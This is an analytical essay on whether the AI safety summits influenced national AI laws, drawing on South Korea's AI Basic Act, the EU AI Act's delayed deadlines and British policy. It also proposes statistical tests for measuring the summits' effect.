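UNESCO's member states, which include nearly every country, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, also before the summits. The recommendation may explain why so many strategies mention human rights and transparency. It does not explain why only some countries went on to pass laws, since nearly all of them had adopted it.

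Trade pressure is easier to see than summit influence because companies and governments put it in writing. CCIA, an American technology industry association, told the Korean government that it had serious concerns about the draft rules on transparency, impact assessments and high-impact AI (CCIA, 2025). The US International Trade Administration also tells American companies to check that they comply before they enter the Korean market (*South Korea AI Basic Act*). CCIA's letter shows that the association tried to change the rules, but not that it succeeded.

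In one case, officials did cite a foreign source. South Korea's ministry explained the country's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for extra safety duties by pointing to the American standard, and noted that California used the same figure and the EU a lower one. This explanation would be good evidence of a summit's influence if it named a summit. Instead, it shows that the government chose between two foreign models and picked the one that would cover fewer developers.

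Britain has also looked abroad for ideas without going through the summits. The government cited Singapore and Canada as models for its new powers to let companies test products under relaxed rules, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

Finally, governments may adopt similar rules because they face the same problem. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, South Korea's in January 2026 and India's in February, and the EU's transparency duties followed in August. Cheap and convincing fake videos had reached all four at about the same time. The governments may also have copied one another, but they knew about public anger over deepfakes without a summit.

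### Why the laws still differ

The Bletchley declaration explicitly allowed governments to take different approaches, and they did. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU as of August 2026. All eight had endorsed the declaration. The EU and South Korea have broad AI laws, while Japan has a law that sets no penalties for private companies. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance, Britain on existing regulators, and India on its data-protection law and an evolving set of institutions. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, so many of its binding rules come from the states.

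China regulates AI in small steps, with separate rules for particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms or AI-generated content. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* connects this approach to a tradition of state-led regulation, and contrasts it with the EU's emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on markets. It also cites a fair criticism that these labels hide disagreements within each system. American states and the White House, for example, disagree sharply about who should regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court, and a summit declaration could do little to settle that dispute.

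Industrial policy is probably the most common reason national AI laws differ. The Korean ministry wrote that its detailed rules would focus on "promoting rather than regulating", and it wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Such measures help local companies grow, but foreign governments have no reason to match them in their own laws.

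Laws also keep changing after they pass. Members of the Korean parliament proposed nine amendments to the AI law in six weeks that summer, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would drop the labelling requirement for simple photo editing. Even if two countries started with the same law, a few years of amendments like these could make their laws differ.

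In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028. The technical standards were late, and the Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms to save European companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The EU then revised the schedule in Regulation 2026/1744. EU lawmakers also resisted some of the simplifications and added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

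This delay creates a problem for countries that followed the EU. South Korea's duties for loan assessment took effect in January 2026, about 22 months before the EU's would under the Commission's proposed dates. Korean companies therefore have to choose their compliance methods before they can see how European regulators apply their rules.

Sovereignty keeps national rules separate in a more practical way, since each government wants a company contact it can reach and powers it can use itself. The British clause would apply to companies anywhere in the world. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office, such as those with a million daily users in the country, to appoint a local representative. A company with a popular chatbot could need a separate representative in every country that passes such a rule, even if the rules were worded identically.

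### What a fair test would need

To test whether a summit changed a national law, researchers would need drafts of the law from before and after the summit, because the date a parliament passed it is a poor guide to when officials chose its contents. They would then look in the later drafts for wording or ideas that first appeared in a summit text. The term "risk-based" would not show a summit's influence, because the European Commission had already proposed a risk-based law in 2021.

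The comparison between countries that attended and countries that did not has a simple form:

effect = (change among attenders) − (change among non-attenders)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of countries with a binding AI law rose from 5% to 30% among those that attended the Bletchley summit and from 2% to 12% among the rest. The share rose by 25 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of attending is 15 points.

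That estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed equally without the summit, which is hard to believe. Britain invited many of the countries with large AI industries or active AI policies, and these were more likely to legislate anyway. Its choice of countries could account for all 15 points. Comparing Kenya with a similar country that Britain did not invite would help, but no uninvited country is similar enough to the United States or China for such a comparison.

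There are also too few cases to measure the effect precisely. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley belong to the EU and share one AI Act, so there are only about 23 separate legal systems. If seven of them passed a law, the rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 49%. A real effect of 15 points could easily go undetected. Later summits are even harder to assess, because 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the remaining countries are a smaller, poorer comparison group.

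A study of public lists of government AI systems offers a method that researchers could adapt. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* tested whether lists that governments adopted within two years of each other were more alike than lists adopted further apart, and found no significant pattern. Applied to laws and summits, the test would have four steps:

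1. Measure how similar each pair of laws is.
2. Compare the average similarity of pairs in which both countries attended with that of pairs in which only one did.
3. Shuffle the labels "attended" and "did not attend" among the countries at random, thousands of times, and repeat the comparison each time.
4. See how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one.

Shuffling countries rather than pairs matters because one unusual law affects every pair it belongs to. Even a clear result would show only that the laws of countries that attended are more alike. As the study of registers explains, finding the cause takes evidence of contact between governments, such as a borrowed template, technical help or an official's account of how a design was chosen.

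The comparisons of national rules described earlier were not designed to show whether the summits changed national laws. White & Case comes closest to judging the effect of international texts in general, writing that the principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 should encourage consistency, "but in practice this does not seem to have worked". Its lawyers follow many countries' rules, so their impression deserves some weight, but they were not judging the summits and did not compare countries that attended with countries that did not.

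### The best reply for the summits

Defenders can object that the summits were never mainly meant to change national laws. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, lists the original aims as better science on the risks of frontier AI, a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation between governments. The summits did produce a scientific report and a round of company frameworks. It would be unfair to call them a failure for not changing laws when they never promised to, but if that was not their main purpose, it is harder to claim that they prevent regulatory silos.

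A stronger reply is that summits lead first to institutes and later to laws. The British committee's proposals fit this account fairly well. The committee praises the AI Security Institute's expertise and lists the lack of legal power to examine models before release as a gap for Parliament to fill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise recommends a narrow law that builds on companies' voluntary commitments, leaves most technical details to competent authorities and seeks more alignment with other countries. If Parliament passes a law like this, historians could trace it back through the institute to the Bletchley summit.

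But the institute, the summits' most useful product in Britain, may also be making a British law less likely for now, because it gives ministers a reason not to legislate. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that British officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. A country without such access would have less to lose by creating one.

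Defenders of the summits might also argue that national laws would have diverged even more without them. Officials who have met can call each other before they publish a draft, and may drop a bad idea on a foreign colleague's advice without anyone recording it. This is plausible but very hard to disprove, since it would leave little trace in a statute. Defenders should therefore look for examples of a draft rule that would have conflicted with another country's and was changed after officials met at a summit. The Korean threshold for safety duties is not an example, because the ministry knew that the EU and California used different figures, and contact between governments did not produce a common one.

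The most convincing defence of the summits is that it is too early to judge their effect on national laws. South Korea took five and a half years to go from its first AI bill to a law in force. At that pace, a law inspired by the Bletchley summit in November 2023 would take effect in about May 2029.
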